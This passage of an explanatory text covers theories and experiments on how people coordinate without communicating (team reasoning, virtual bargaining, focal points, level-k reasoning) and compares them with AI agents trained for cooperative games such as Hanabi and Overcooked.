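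Gold and Sugden rule out this example by assumption. They require U to treat the players symmetrically and to rise with their payoffs, and they consider only dilemmas in which mutual cooperation beats an even chance of being the exploiter or the victim. The difficulty doesn't arise in Hi-Lo or the stag hunt, because each has only one Pareto-optimal outcome. Symmetry doesn't help in the custody dispute from the section on commitment, in which one parent must insist and the other yield, because the two good outcomes, with payoffs (3, 2) and (2, 3), score equally on any symmetric U. The fourth premise is then false, and Gold and Sugden leave open what a team should do.

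The economist John Roemer's concept of Kantian equilibrium gives similar answers without treating the pair as an agent. In its simplest form, each player asks which action they would most like everybody to take, judging only by their own payoff. In the three games, the answers are to cooperate, play Hi and hunt stag. The rule takes little computation and needs no measure of the group's welfare. It also doesn't require a player to predict that the partner will choose the same action. But Kantian reasoning doesn't protect Alice from a partner who ignores it, and it works badly when players need to do different things. In the custody dispute, the best common rule is for each parent to insist half the time. This gives each an expected payoff of 1.25, which is less than either would get by yielding to a parent who insists.

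### Agreements that nobody has to discuss

In virtual bargaining, players keep their own objectives and don't need to identify with a group. Each player works out what they would all agree on if they could talk, then acts on that agreement without talking. Misyak, Chater and colleagues proposed the idea in 2014 for games in which each player chooses once, at the same time. *The Cognitive Foundations of Tacit Commitments* (Melkonyan, Zeitoun and Chater, 2021) extends it to games with several moves.

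1. For each possible agreement, meaning a strategy for each player, work out two payoffs: what I get if my partner keeps the agreement, and what I get if I keep it while my partner plays a best response to my part. The lower of these is my worst payoff.
2. Discard any agreement in which a player could raise their own worst payoff by changing only their own part. The remaining agreements are feasible.
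3. Choose among these by Nash bargaining, a rule that John Nash proposed in 1950. Each player has a fallback, which is their lowest worst payoff in any feasible agreement. The chosen agreement is the one for which the two players' gains over their fallbacks have the largest product.

The second step rules out cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma played once. If Alice agrees to mutual cooperation, her worst payoff is 0, because Bob's best response is to defect. She can guarantee herself 1 by defecting instead. Only mutual defection is feasible, so virtual bargaining passes the safety test here by ruling out cooperation.

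In the stag hunt, Bob's best response to stag is stag, so an agreement to hunt stag has a worst payoff of 4. Agreeing to hunt hare is also feasible, but its worst payoff is 3, so the bargaining step selects stag. In Hi-Lo it selects Hi in the same way. However, the "worst payoff" in the stag hunt only allows for a partner who keeps the agreement or responds to it selfishly, not for one who hunts hare because he doubts Alice. That doubt is why the stag hunt is difficult. Alice has to be confident that Bob is a virtual bargainer too, and the theory doesn't explain how she could get that confidence.

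Some feasible agreements are not Nash equilibria. Suppose two shops set prices once, have no costs, and each sells 6 − 2 × (its own price) + (the other's price) units. In equilibrium both charge 2 and earn 8. Melkonyan and colleagues' formula gives an agreed price of about 2.14, at which both earn about 8.27. If one shop cheats, its best response is a price of about 2.04. The other shop then still earns about 8.04, more than in equilibrium, so each can risk being undercut. Customers pay more under the agreement, and Melkonyan and colleagues describe such collusion as the dark side of virtual bargaining.

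### Tacit commitment over several moves

When an interaction has many steps, the players can arrange it so that neither has much to lose at any one time. Melkonyan and colleagues give the example of two farmers who help each other harvest. If Alice works on Bob's farm for the first half of the harvest and he is supposed to work on hers for the second, he can leave after the first half, when she has received nothing. If they alternate days, he can cheat her of at most one day's work, so alternating has a much better worst payoff.

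In Aumann's version of the Centipede game, there are two piles of money, $1 and $4, and Alice and Bob alternate turns, up to three each, with Alice going first. A player can take the larger pile, which ends the game and leaves the smaller pile for the other, or pass, which doubles both piles. If both always pass, Alice ends with $256 and Bob with $64. But Bob could take $128 at his last turn instead. Expecting this, Alice would take $64 at her own last turn, since passing would leave her with $32. Bob would therefore stop one turn before that. The same reasoning applies at every earlier turn, so Alice takes $4 at the start and leaves Bob $1.

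Suppose they consider an agreement to always pass. Alice's worst payoff is $32, which she gets if Bob takes the pile at his last turn. If she instead planned to take $64 at her last turn, Bob's best response would be to take $32 just before that, leaving her with $8. Bob's worst payoff from always passing is $64, because Alice does best by passing too. If he instead planned to take the pile at his last turn, she would take it first and leave him $16. According to Melkonyan and colleagues, the only other feasible agreements end with Alice taking the $4 immediately, so the players tacitly agree to pass every time.

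Similar reasoning applies to the Prisoner's Dilemma repeated a known number of times. Suppose each player agrees to cooperate until the other defects, and to defect from then on. As with tit for tat, the best response is to defect only in the last round. With the payoffs used here, a player who keeps the agreement in a game of *n* rounds then gets 2(*n* − 1), while two players who always defect get *n* each. These payoffs are equal for two rounds, and the agreement is better for three or more. Over 20 rounds, a player who keeps the agreement gets 38, compared with 20 if both always defect. If Alice planned to defect in the last round, Bob's best response would be to defect one round earlier, which would lower her worst payoff from 38 to 37.

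These calculations compare only plans that don't involve chance. In the Centipede game, suppose Alice plans to toss a coin at her last turn and take the $64 if it lands heads. On the turn before, Bob still does better by passing, which gives him an expected $72, than by taking the pile for $32. If he takes the pile at his last turn whenever he reaches it, Alice expects $48. This is more than $32, so always passing fails the theory's feasibility test if players may randomise. A coin toss in the last round has the same effect in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

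The more basic question is why a self-interested player would keep the agreement. Bob's last pass costs him $64, and the game then ends. Melkonyan and colleagues show that cooperation depends on the players not reopening the bargain. If they imagine a new bargain before each move, Bob takes the pile at his last turn, and both games unravel as in the standard analysis.

Melkonyan and colleagues defend tacit commitment with the example of a petrol station on an empty road. Filling a car costs the attendant 4 and is worth 8 to the motorist, who is supposed to pay 6, so each gains 2 from the sale. If the motorist refuses to pay, the attendant can start a fight that leaves each of them 10 worse off. Fighting at that point would only add to the attendant's loss, so by standard reasoning the threat is empty and no sale takes place. But a motorist who thinks a fight is at least 60% likely expects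 to gain at most 8 − (0.6 × 10) = 2 from refusing, which is no better than paying. An attendant known to stick to agreements therefore does better than one known to reconsider, and Melkonyan and colleagues suggest that anger helps make such threats believable.

This reply shows that a reputation for commitment is beneficial, but it doesn't give Bob a reason to pass at the end of the Centipede game, when Alice can no longer do anything to him. Melkonyan and colleagues accept that players may defect in the last round. In a long game, a virtual bargainer whose partner defects at the end still does far better than a player who stops at the start.

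### Which bargain both players will assume

Two virtual bargainers also need to imagine the same bargaining process. Suppose one feasible agreement would give Alice and Bob gains of 3 and 8 over their fallbacks, and another would give them 4 and 5. Nash's rule maximizes the product of the gains, so it picks the first agreement, whose product is 24 rather than 20. A rule that maximizes the smaller gain picks the second. If Alice assumes one rule and Bob the other, they each do their part of a different agreement.

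Melkonyan and colleagues say that they chose Nash's rule for concreteness and simplicity, and that any theory of bargaining could replace it. They also accept that players who can't tell how the bargaining would end won't reliably reach a tacit agreement. This problem is minor in Hi-Lo and the stag hunt because one feasible agreement is better for both players than all the others, so any sensible rule will select it. In the custody dispute, Nash's rule gives a tie between the two good outcomes. Players who agree to take turns face the same difficulty if they have no way to decide who goes first.

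The method can also take a lot of computation. Each player in the Centipede game has only eight plans, but the number of plans in a 20-round Prisoner's Dilemma is far too large to list. Melkonyan and colleagues reply that players don't have to work through the whole game in advance. At each point, they need only imagine what they would have agreed beforehand about the situation they are in.

### Coordination by logic alone

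Another approach is to look for principles so compelling that any two rational players would follow them, even players from different planets. Goranko, Kuusisto and Rönnholm (2017), in *Rational coordination with no communication or conventions*, study games in which the players all win or all lose, and allow only structural principles, which ignore the names of the players and options. A player can therefore use the pattern of winning combinations, but not a custom such as driving on the right.

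The simplest principles are never to choose an option that cannot win, and always to choose one that is certain to win. Stronger principles work by elimination. Suppose Alice picks 1, 3 or 5, Bob picks 2, 4 or 6, and they win if their numbers are next to each other. Alice's 3 wins with 2 or 4, while 1 wins only with 2, so she rules out 1. Bob rules out 6 in the same way. If each knows that the other has done this, Alice can also rule out 5 and Bob can rule out 2, which leaves the winning pair of 3 and 4.

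Other principles use symmetry. Suppose Alice chooses one of three doors and Bob one of five keys. One key fits the first door, two fit the second and two fit the third. The second and third doors have more keys, but any reason Alice has for choosing one of them is equally a reason for choosing the other, so Bob can't tell which she would pick. Alice should therefore choose the first door, and Bob its key.

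Goranko and colleagues find it hard to say where such principles stop being purely rational. In one of their games, Alice and Bob each have three options. One of Alice's options wins only with one of Bob's, and each of her other two wins with either of his other two. A player could choose an option that wins with as many of the partner's options as possible, or choose the option from the only pair that win just with each other. The players win if they both use the same principle, but lose if they use different ones.

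They also prove that no structural principle can solve certain games. The simplest has two winning pairs that are exactly alike, such as two equally good meeting places. They construct a single rule that would win every other game, but it relies on an arbitrary way of coding games as strings of digits, so players would have to agree on the code beforehand.

Whether Hi-Lo is in the unsolvable class depends on what counts as winning. If any match is a win, Hi and Lo are two identical winning pairs, and the players cannot use a structural principle to choose between them. If only matching on Hi is a win, Lo can never win, so the players can choose Hi by the simplest principle. They can use this principle only if they already share the aim of reaching the best outcome for both, which the third premise of team reasoning assumes.

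## How people coordinate without exhaustive reasoning

Two players trying to meet at one of two equally good places can't coordinate by logic alone, because the payoffs give them no reason to prefer either place. But people who know the names of the places often do meet. All the players in the experiments below are people, and in most of the games they earn something only if their choices match.

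### Focal points

In informal tests reported in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling asked people to name heads or tails, imagining that they would win a prize if an unseen partner named the same side. Of 42 people, 36 said heads. Two of them picked at random would match about 75% of the time, compared with 50% if each tossed a coin. He also asked where and when they would try to meet somebody in New York without having agreed on a place or time. Most chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon.

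Schelling called such an option a focal point, meaning one that players converge on because it stands out to all of them. Using one takes very little reasoning but requires a shared background. His respondents lived in New Haven, Connecticut, and trains from there arrive at Grand Central. Visitors from another country might have chosen the Statue of Liberty.

Schelling's questions leave open whether people chose heads in order to match or just because it came to mind first. To find out, Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994), in *The Nature of Salience*, told one group of about 90 students to give any answer they liked and another group of about 90 to try to match a partner. Asked to name a positive number, 11% of the first group chose 7, its most common answer, while 40% of the second group chose 1. Many of the students trying to match seem to have looked for a number that both partners could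 single out, and chosen 1 because it is the smallest. They were not just naming the first number they thought of, or the number they expected others to think of first.

This result fits team reasoning, in which players look for a rule that would work well if both followed it. Level-k reasoning offers another explanation of focal points, in which some players choose whatever appeals to them, others choose what they expect those players to choose, and so on. The two explanations often predict the same choice, so later experiments measured each kind of reasoning separately.

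In *Failing to utilize potentially effective focal points*, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2024) gave undergraduates in San Diego three cards, two naming American presidents and one naming a Chinese city. Each student shuffled the cards, so their order could not serve as a clue, and earned $5 if they chose the same card as an unknown partner. Other students instead earned $5 if they and their partner both chose the card that an earlier participant had judged to be different from the rest.

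| Cards | Chose the city when trying to match | Chose the city when looking for the different card |
|---|---|---|
| Buchanan, Pierce, Tianjin | 64% | 87% |
| Buchanan, Pierce, Shanghai | 74% | 94% |
| Lincoln, Washington, Shanghai | 38% | 92% |
| Lincoln, Washington, Tianjin | 22% | 80% |

The city is the odd one out in every row, and most students could see this when they looked for it. But when the presidents were famous, few students used the city to coordinate. With Lincoln, Washington and Shanghai, two students trying to match would have succeeded about a third of the time, no better than chance. They would have matched more than 80% of the time if they had looked for the different card.

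A second experiment used photographs of three women and one man. When all four were unknown, 57% of the students trying to match chose the man, but when all four were celebrities, only 35% did. Gneezy and Rottenstreich conclude that famous options make people shift from team reasoning to guessing which option others will find most striking. The students guessed this way even though it works only when a single option is famous.

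The 64% result is weaker evidence for team reasoning with obscure names than it appears. When other students picked any card they liked from Buchanan, Pierce and Tianjin, 48% picked Tianjin. Some of the students trying to match may have chosen it for the same reason. The participants also all came from one university, so they shared much of the knowledge that makes a name famous or obscure.

### Slightly unequal payoffs

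Focal points work best when the players don't care which option they match on. Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008), in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, asked people in Chicago to choose between the AT&T Building and the Sears Tower, the city's best-known skyscraper. When matching on either building paid both players the same amount, 90% of 60 people chose the Sears Tower, which implies a match 82% of the time. In another version, matching on one building paid one player $100 and the other $101, and matching on the other building reversed the amounts. Only 60% of 99 people then chose the Sears Tower, so pairs would match only about half the time.

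The Sears Tower stands out just as much in the second version, and $1 is trivial beside the risk of losing $100, so two team reasoners would both go there. Level-k reasoning explains the failure better. If each player first considers which building pays them more, they start from different buildings, and a few further steps of reasoning may not bring them together. In some of the other two-option games that Crawford and colleagues tested, a payoff difference of 2% made people match less often than if they had chosen at random. This would happen if players leaned towards different options.

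The sums in the skyscraper game seem to have been hypothetical, since Crawford and colleagues asked participants to imagine playing it, but this may not explain their result. Parravano and Poulsen (2015) varied the size of the stakes and found that larger stakes improved coordination on the salient option when payoffs were symmetric but made no difference when they were asymmetric.

Schelling's own results already hinted at the problem. In one of his questions, one player would get more if both said heads and the other would get more if both said tails. In the first role, 16 of 22 people chose heads, as did 15 of 22 in the second. At those rates, a random pair with one person from each role would match only 58% of the time.

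Unequal payoffs and conflicting interests usually occur together, so either could be what makes it harder for people to coordinate using labels. But a game can give one player more than the other at every match while both still prefer the same match. Isoni, Sugden and Zheng (2020), in *The Pizza Night Game*, designed a game to separate the two and found that inequality by itself did not stop people from using labels to coordinate, which suggests that the difficulty comes from conflict. According to Faillo, Smerilli and Sugden (2017), in *Bounded best-response and collective-optimality reasoning in coordination games*, an earlier experiment by Isoni and others presented similar games as bargaining problems and found that conflict lowered the rate of coordination, though it remained better than chance.

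### Team reasoning against level-k

In Hi-Lo with two options, nearly everybody chooses Hi. The choice doesn't reveal how they reason, because a team reasoner and a level-1 player both choose Hi.

*Explaining Focal Points* (Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues, 2010) used games in which level-k reasoning and team reasoning lead to different choices. In a typical game, two players choose among five options. Matching on any of the first four pays each player 10, and matching on the fifth pays each 9. The labels don't help them coordinate. A level-1 player, who expects the partner to choose at random, picks one of the options that pay 10. Two such players match a quarter of the time and average 2.5 each. Team reasoners notice that the fifth option is the only one they can both identify, so they choose it and get 9 each.

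In Amsterdam, large majorities chose the option that paid 9. In Nottingham, people chose all five options about equally often, which fits neither theory. Bardsley and colleagues found a similar contrast in games with place names. Dutch players chose among Mannheim, Berlin, Brussels, Lisbon and Madrid. Only 17% guessed that someone choosing freely would pick Mannheim, but 44% chose it when trying to match. English players chose among Calais, Berlin, Paris, Prague and Rome. They ignored Calais, the only non-capital, and 61% chose Paris, which was also the most common guess about what others would pick.

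These results don't establish that the Dutch are more likely than the English to reason as teams, because the two experiments used different labels and players went back and forth between the two kinds of game. Bardsley and colleagues suggest that looking for the odd one out among the Dutch labels may have prompted people to do the same with the payoffs. If so, the type of reasoning people use depends partly on what they have just been doing, and habit is a serious alternative to any explanation based on the game itself.

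Crawford and colleagues also ran games in which players chose among three slices of a pie, one of which was a different colour. Faillo and colleagues report these results. Each pair of numbers gives the two players' payoffs if both choose the corresponding slice.

| First slice | Second slice | Differently coloured slice | Share choosing the coloured slice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 5 | 5, 6 | 5, 5 | 90% |
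| 10, 5 | 5, 10 | 5, 5 | 83% |
| 6, 5 | 5, 6 | 7, 5 | 29% |
| 6, 7 | 7, 6 | 7, 5 | 7% |

In the first game, a level-1 player chooses the slice that pays them 6, a level-2 player chooses the slice that pays their partner 6, and no level leads to the coloured slice. Yet 90% of players chose the coloured slice, so level-k reasoning predicts this game badly. Team reasoning fails to predict what players chose in the last two games. In the third game, the coloured slice gives the pair a total of 12. If both players choose at random between the other two slices, they match half the time and their expected total is 5.5. The coloured slice is therefore better for the pair, but 71% of players chose a different one.

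Faillo and colleagues looked for the features of games that make people switch between the two kinds of reasoning. Each participant played 18 games by choosing among three circles of the same colour, with payoffs in euros. Two of the equilibria were mirror images of each other, and the third was always best for the pair because it was the only one that both could identify. People chose the third option more often when its payoffs were more equal than those of the alternatives. They chose it less often when both players would have earned more by matching on either alternative, as when two circles pay 10 each and the third pays 9 each. To choose 9 there, a player has to see that neither player can tell which 10 the other will pick. In another experiment that Faillo and colleagues cite, players rarely mentioned this difficulty in the advice they sent each other.

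Some researchers conclude that no single theory will explain coordination. *Focal Points Revisited* (Bardsley and Ule, 2017) tested team reasoning against level-k reasoning in games that resemble Hi-Lo, except that a mismatch also pays something. The amounts were chosen so that level-k players would miss the best outcome, and the players' choices fitted team reasoning better. But players can also reach the best outcome by what some psychologists call Stackelberg reasoning, in which each chooses as if the partner could foresee the choice and respond to it. In Hi-Lo, a player who reasons this way expects 2 from Hi and 1 from Lo, and so chooses Hi. The same reasoning leads a player to hunt stag in the stag hunt. The two kinds of reasoning differ in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where Stackelberg reasoners defect but team reasoners may cooperate.

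In 2016, Jennifer Misyak, Takao Noguchi and Nick Chater tested virtual bargaining in an experiment where two people with a common goal could communicate only by very simple signals whose meaning they had not agreed in advance. Partners understood each other even when the same signal had opposite meanings on different trials, depending on circumstances both could see. People who work out what they would have agreed should be able to do this, but so should team reasoners, since the partners had a common goal. The experiment therefore supports joint reasoning in general more than virtual bargaining in particular.

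### How many steps people take

Guessing games measure depth of reasoning more directly. Every player chooses a number from 0 to 100, and the player closest to two-thirds of the average wins a prize. A level-1 player expects the others to choose at random and average 50, and so chooses 33. A level-2 player chooses 22, and a level-3 player 15. Repeating this reasoning indefinitely leads to 0, the only equilibrium.

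In one game, 19,196 people competed online for 5,000 Danish kroner by trying to guess two-thirds of the average guess. Only about 2% chose the equilibrium, 0, and most chose numbers around 30. This fits level-k reasoning with one or two steps. It doesn't show that people are incapable of more steps, since a player who understands the whole argument but doubts that others do should not choose 0. If that player expects an average of 30, for example, the best guess is 20.

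Other tasks suggest that people can go deeper than they do in guessing games. *The Curse of Shared Knowledge* (Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet, 2020) reviews this research and reports that adults may reliably follow up to four levels of beliefs about beliefs. Levels are easier to follow when each one concerns a different person, as in "Alice thinks that Bob thinks that Carol knows", than when the same two people keep thinking about each other. The harder kind is the regress that arises when two players of a game try to predict each other.

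### Groups that settle on the worst outcome

People do much worse when many of them have to coordinate and the best outcome is risky. John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil demonstrated this in 1990 with a version of the stag hunt for large groups. Each player chooses a whole number from 1 to 7 and earns, in dollars,

0.60 + 0.20 × *the lowest number anyone chose* − 0.10 × *the player's own number*.

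Each player earns $1.30 if everybody chooses 7 and $0.70 if everybody chooses 1. Everybody choosing the same number is an equilibrium for any number from 1 to 7. A player who chooses 7 when somebody else chooses 1 earns only $0.10, while choosing 1 guarantees $0.70.

The experiment had 107 students in seven groups of 14 to 16. They played ten rounds and learned the lowest number chosen after each one. Most began with fairly high numbers, but by the tenth round 72% were choosing 1, the worst of the seven equilibria. Pairs who played together repeatedly did far better, and most of them reached 7.

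A short calculation shows why group size matters. Suppose a player expects everybody else to choose either 7 or 1. Choosing 7 is better than choosing 1 only if the player is more than 50% sure that all the others will choose 7. A player who is 95% sure of a single partner is well above that threshold. In a group of 15, a player who is 95% sure of each of the others separately is only 49% sure of all 14.

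*Coordination Results*, a classroom exercise with the same payoffs, helps check whether players misunderstood the game. Six students chose 1 in the first round, and 12 did in the second. In the fifth round, the payoffs changed so that players no longer lost anything by choosing a number above the lowest, and only one student chose 1. When the original payoffs returned in the sixth round, 12 students again chose 1. The exercise was small and was not a controlled experiment, but it suggests that the students understood the payoffs and chose 1 to protect themselves.

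In *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results*, Crawford (1991) likewise attributes the outcome to the players' uncertainty about each other, and explains it as players gradually adjusting to experience. Early choices also seem to set a precedent. In 1991, Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil tested a game in which payoffs depended on the group's median choice instead of its lowest, and the first round's median persisted through all the later rounds. The players may have taken the first median as a focal point, or each may have kept doing what had just worked, and their choices would look the same in either case.

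These failures count against the idea that people automatically reason as a team, since the best plan for a team in which everybody takes part is to choose 7. They are compatible with Bacharach's version of the theory, in which a player also considers how likely the others are to see the game as a shared problem, because in a large group at least one person probably won't see it that way.

Some simple changes to a game help players coordinate. In *Loss-Avoidance and Forward Induction in Experimental Coordination Games*, Cachon and Camerer (1996) charged players a fee high enough that the equilibrium they had been playing would lose them money, and groups then moved to better equilibria. In the game above, for example, a fee of $0.80 would turn the safe choice of 1 into a certain loss of $0.10.

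When paying the fee is optional, the improvement in coordination has a strategic explanation. A person who pays to play must expect to earn the fee back, and the others can infer this. But coordination also improved when everybody had to pay, and players can't infer anyone's intentions from a mandatory payment. Cachon and Camerer conclude that people expect others to avoid options that are sure to lose money. The fee lowers every payoff by the same amount, so it doesn't change a player's best response, but like a focal point, it draws everybody's attention to the same part of the game.

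### Public announcements and shared knowledge

In the electronic mail game, a single event that both players are nearly sure to have noticed helps them more than a hundred confirmations do. People seem to be sensitive to this difference. In 2014, Kyle Thomas and colleagues published experiments in which two merchants could each work alone for a safe profit or try to work together for a larger one that required both to take part. Participants learned of the opportunity either privately, through messages that also told them what their partner knew, or from a loudspeaker that everybody in the market could hear. They tried to work together most often after the public announcement.

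Bolander and colleagues report that studies of other situations, including charity and helping in an emergency, consistently find such a difference between public and private information. Besides announcements, they list eye contact, public rituals and shared sights and sounds as ways in which people establish common knowledge without working through its levels. In the same experiments, people had trouble telling one level of shared knowledge from another, and in the market experiments their attempts to coordinate did not track the payoffs. The second finding is hard to reconcile with any theory in which players weigh the risk of working together against its reward. People may instead habitually treat public announcements as a cue to act together.

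Bolander and colleagues then tested what people do when knowledge is shared to several levels but is not common knowledge. In their game, two colleagues arrive at work ten minutes apart, between 8:10 and 9:10. Each knows only their own arrival time and chooses between the canteen and the office. They want to meet in the canteen, but only if both arrive before 9:00. Anyone who arrives at 9:00 or later must go to the office.

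A player who arrives at 8:50 may have a colleague who arrives at 9:00 and can't come to the canteen, so going there is risky. A player who arrives at 8:40 knows that both are in time for the canteen, but the colleague may have arrived at 8:50 and decided not to risk it. The same doubt extends to 8:30 and every earlier time. Two players can rule out a mismatch only if both always go to the office.

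In the main experiment, 680 participants recruited online played in pairs for up to ten rounds. Each started with a $10 bonus and lost part of it every round. A player who claimed to be very certain of matching lost 1 cent if both went to the canteen, 2 cents if both went to their offices, and $9.21 if they mismatched. Players who claimed less certainty lost less from a mismatch. Two players who always went to their offices and claimed to be very certain would have kept $9.80 each. The average participant kept $2.36, and only 46 of the 340 pairs finished all ten rounds with any bonus left.

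About 90% of players who arrived at 8:40 chose the canteen, as did about half of those who arrived at 8:50, and these rates barely changed over the rounds. Another 122 students at a Danish technical university played a 30-round version without real money and behaved much the same way. Fewer than 4% of all participants correctly answered that no arrival time makes the canteen safe. When the researchers asked about arriving at 8:10, 89% said it was common knowledge that both players were in time.

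Bolander and colleagues conclude that people can't tell a few levels of shared knowledge from common knowledge. The answers about safety support this, though "common knowledge" also has a looser everyday meaning, which may account for some of the 89%. The players' choices are weaker evidence, because a player who understands the whole argument can still do better by going to the canteen, even though everyone would do better if they all went to the office. Suppose such a player arrives at 8:40. The colleague is equally likely to have arrived at 8:30, when at least 90% of people go to the canteen, or at 8:50, when half do. The player would therefore match the colleague about 70% of the time by going to the canteen and about 30% of the time by going to the office.

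Poor reasoning explains only some of the players' losses. Once most people go to the canteen at 8:40, no single player can escape the danger by reasoning better. No cut-off time would solve the problem either, because a player who arrives at the last acceptable time has a 50% chance of having a colleague who arrived ten minutes later. A public announcement that both had arrived in time would remove the doubt.

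### Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma

Matching games test whether people can select the same option, but the Prisoner's Dilemma also tests whether they resist an incentive to defect. Many do, even when they play once with a stranger. In a 2018 meta-study of Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, Friederike Mengel found that cooperation in games played once depended mainly on how much a player would lose by cooperating with a defector. When the same two people played a known number of times, it depended more on how much a player would gain by defecting on a cooperator.

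A purely selfish player would defect in the one-shot game whatever these amounts were. The pattern fits people who are willing to cooperate if their partner does but fear being the only one, as in Sugden's version of team reasoning. Altruism could also produce it, because an altruist gives up more to help a defector when the loss from cooperating alone is larger. A habit from daily life, where people often meet again and have good reason to cooperate, could produce it too.

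In 2018, Matthew Embrey, Guillaume Fréchette and Sevgi Yuksel published a meta-analysis and a new experiment on games with a known last round. Contrary to what backward reasoning predicts, the payoffs and the number of rounds both affected how much people cooperated at first. With experience, people came to follow a simple plan of cooperating until a certain round, as long as their partner did too, and then defecting. As they played more games, the first defection came earlier.

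In ten-round games, experienced players still cooperate in the early rounds and stop only near the end. This doesn't fit the explanation that players cooperate because they can't keep track of the last round, since they evidently count the rounds. It fits better with the theory of Kreps and his colleagues, in which a selfish player imitates a reciprocating one until the end is near. It also fits level-k reasoning, if experience teaches people to plan one step further ahead than their partners. Misunderstanding may explain some of the cooperation in the first few games, but it can't easily explain this pattern in experienced players.

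Melkonyan and colleagues cite similar results for the Centipede game, in which people often pass the growing piles of money back and forth for several turns. They offer virtual bargaining as an explanation but acknowledge that others explain such behaviour by altruism, moral feeling or habit. The theory has a harder time explaining why defection gradually spreads to earlier rounds of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, because virtual bargainers would agree to cooperate in every round. The spread looks more like people learning when to stop trusting each other than keeping a tacit agreement.

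## People compared with formal and artificial agents

The claim that people are unusually good at coordinating can mean that they do better than equilibrium theory predicts, or that they do better than artificial agents at the same task. The experiments in the last section support the first claim, because most people say heads when they need to match a partner, even though the payoffs give them no reason to prefer it to tails. The second claim doesn't follow from the first, because an artificial agent doesn't have to choose in the way equilibrium theory describes. It may have learned from practice or from a large amount of human writing.

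### Private conventions

A common way to train an artificial agent is self-play, in which the agent plays many games with itself and adjusts its behaviour to score more. Self-play has worked very well in competitive games such as Go, but it causes a problem in cooperative ones. Suppose two players score only when they go to the same one of two equally good meeting places. An agent trained by self-play could settle on either place, and it would then score perfectly with a copy of itself. But if Alice and Bob train their agents separately, there is a 50% chance that the agents settle on different places and never score together.

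Much of the research uses the card game Hanabi, in which players see each other's cards but not their own. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or gives a hint that points out every card of one colour or number in a partner's hand. The players try to build five coloured stacks from 1 to 5, for a maximum score of 25, and a third failed play ends the game. Because hints are limited, good players give them extra meaning. One pair of agents might learn that a hint about red means "play your newest card", while another learns that it means "discard your oldest". Both codes work, but an agent that uses one will misread an agent that uses the other. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) reports that a leading method averages 24.61 points when its agents play with each other, but that agents trained by self-play often do badly with new teammates.

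The same thing happens in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a cramped kitchen and score by delivering soup. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained several agents separately by self-play and compared what they did in identical situations. In a kitchen where the cooks walk around a ring, some agents holding an onion in the bottom left corner preferred to go clockwise and others anticlockwise. Either direction works if both cooks use it, but two cooks going opposite ways will block each other. The agents formed these conventions even though they had trained in many different kitchens.

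### Two early remedies

Hengyuan Hu and colleagues proposed two influential remedies, other-play in 2020 and off-belief learning in 2021.

Other-play prevents an agent from relying on differences that are only labels. During training, it randomly swaps interchangeable parts of the game, such as the colours in Hanabi, for one of the players. A code in which red has a special meaning then stops working, because the partner may see red as blue. In the last section's game, with four options worth 10 and one worth 9, an agent trained this way does best by choosing the 9, as team reasoners do. But the designer has to specify which parts of the game are interchangeable, and other-play can't remove conventions that depend on real differences, such as whether a hint refers to the newest card or the oldest.

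In off-belief learning, a level-1 agent interprets its partner's past actions as if the partner had chosen them at random. If Alice points out Bob's red cards, Bob learns which cards are red and almost nothing else. At level 2, Bob interprets the hint as if a level-1 player had given it. Such a player tends to give useful hints, so he can infer that a red card is probably worth playing. Each higher level interprets past actions as if they came from the level below. This resembles level-k reasoning, except that the agent expects its partner's future actions to follow the policy the agent is learning. Everyone who uses the method starts from the same random player, which leaves less room for private codes.

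### Hanabi with unfamiliar partners

Testing many agents with live people is expensive, so Dizdarević and colleagues built "human proxies". They trained agents to imitate players in 101,096 two-player games from the website hanab.live, then improved them through self-play with a penalty for departing from the human style. The proxies' top-ranked move matched the person's move 63% of the time. Other agents then played with the proxies without having played with them before.

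| Agent playing with the human proxies | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Human proxies themselves | 22.76 | 23 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 21.04 | 22 |
| Agent trained to partner an imitation of people | 19.41 | 20 |
| Other-play | 13.91 | 19 |
| Self-play | 10.16 | 14 |
| DeepSeek-R1, given a description of the players' conventions | 9.91 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1, without the description | 5.43 | 0 |

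Off-belief learning came within two points of the proxies without using any human games. DeepSeek-R1, a language model from early 2025, did much worse, with a median score of 0. Three failed plays reduced the score to 0 in this test, so at least half its games ended that way. It played 100 games, compared with 1,000 for the other agents.

The agent in the third row learned from the 1,858 two-player games that the researchers made public. When they trained the same kind of agent on the full dataset, it scored 22.59, almost as much as the proxies. The third-row agent therefore seems to have lacked mainly knowledge of how these particular people play. But the proxies learned from the same data, so the higher score may overstate how well the agent would do with live players.

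The players on hanab.live are also unusual strangers, because their community publishes and teaches a system of conventions. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI Agents* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) compared 425 of their games with games between off-belief agents. The level-5 agents averaged 24.16 points and the people 18.52. But the public games in Dizdarević and colleagues' dataset, which come from the same website and are skewed towards high scores, average about 23.4. The agents therefore lead by more than five points or by less than one, depending on which human games are used. In both comparisons, the agents played with partners trained in the same way, and the people played with partners who had learned the same conventions.

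Agents that score higher don't necessarily communicate more through their hints. In *The Convention Gap*, Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026) measure how much players gain from information beyond the literal content of hints. Suppose the hints and visible cards leave eight equally likely possibilities for a card, three of them playable. Based on the literal information alone, playing the card would fail 62.5% of the time. If players who take such risks fail only 30% of the time, the convention gap is the difference, 32.5 percentage points. Fukushima and colleagues prove that the gap averages zero if the partner's choices convey nothing beyond their literal content and the player has no outside information. A positive gap doesn't prove that the players share a convention, since it also appears if a partner prefers to point out playable cards.

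The gap was 26.2 points for pairs of people, 1.6 for level-1 off-belief agents and 21.7 for level-5 agents. Fukushima and Puphal found that the people's advantage came mostly from hints that touch one card but mean the partner should play another. After an indirect colour hint of this kind, the gap was 61.3 points for people and 13.7 for level-5 agents. People did this in only 2.6% of their plays, but no level of off-belief learning was nearly as successful at it.

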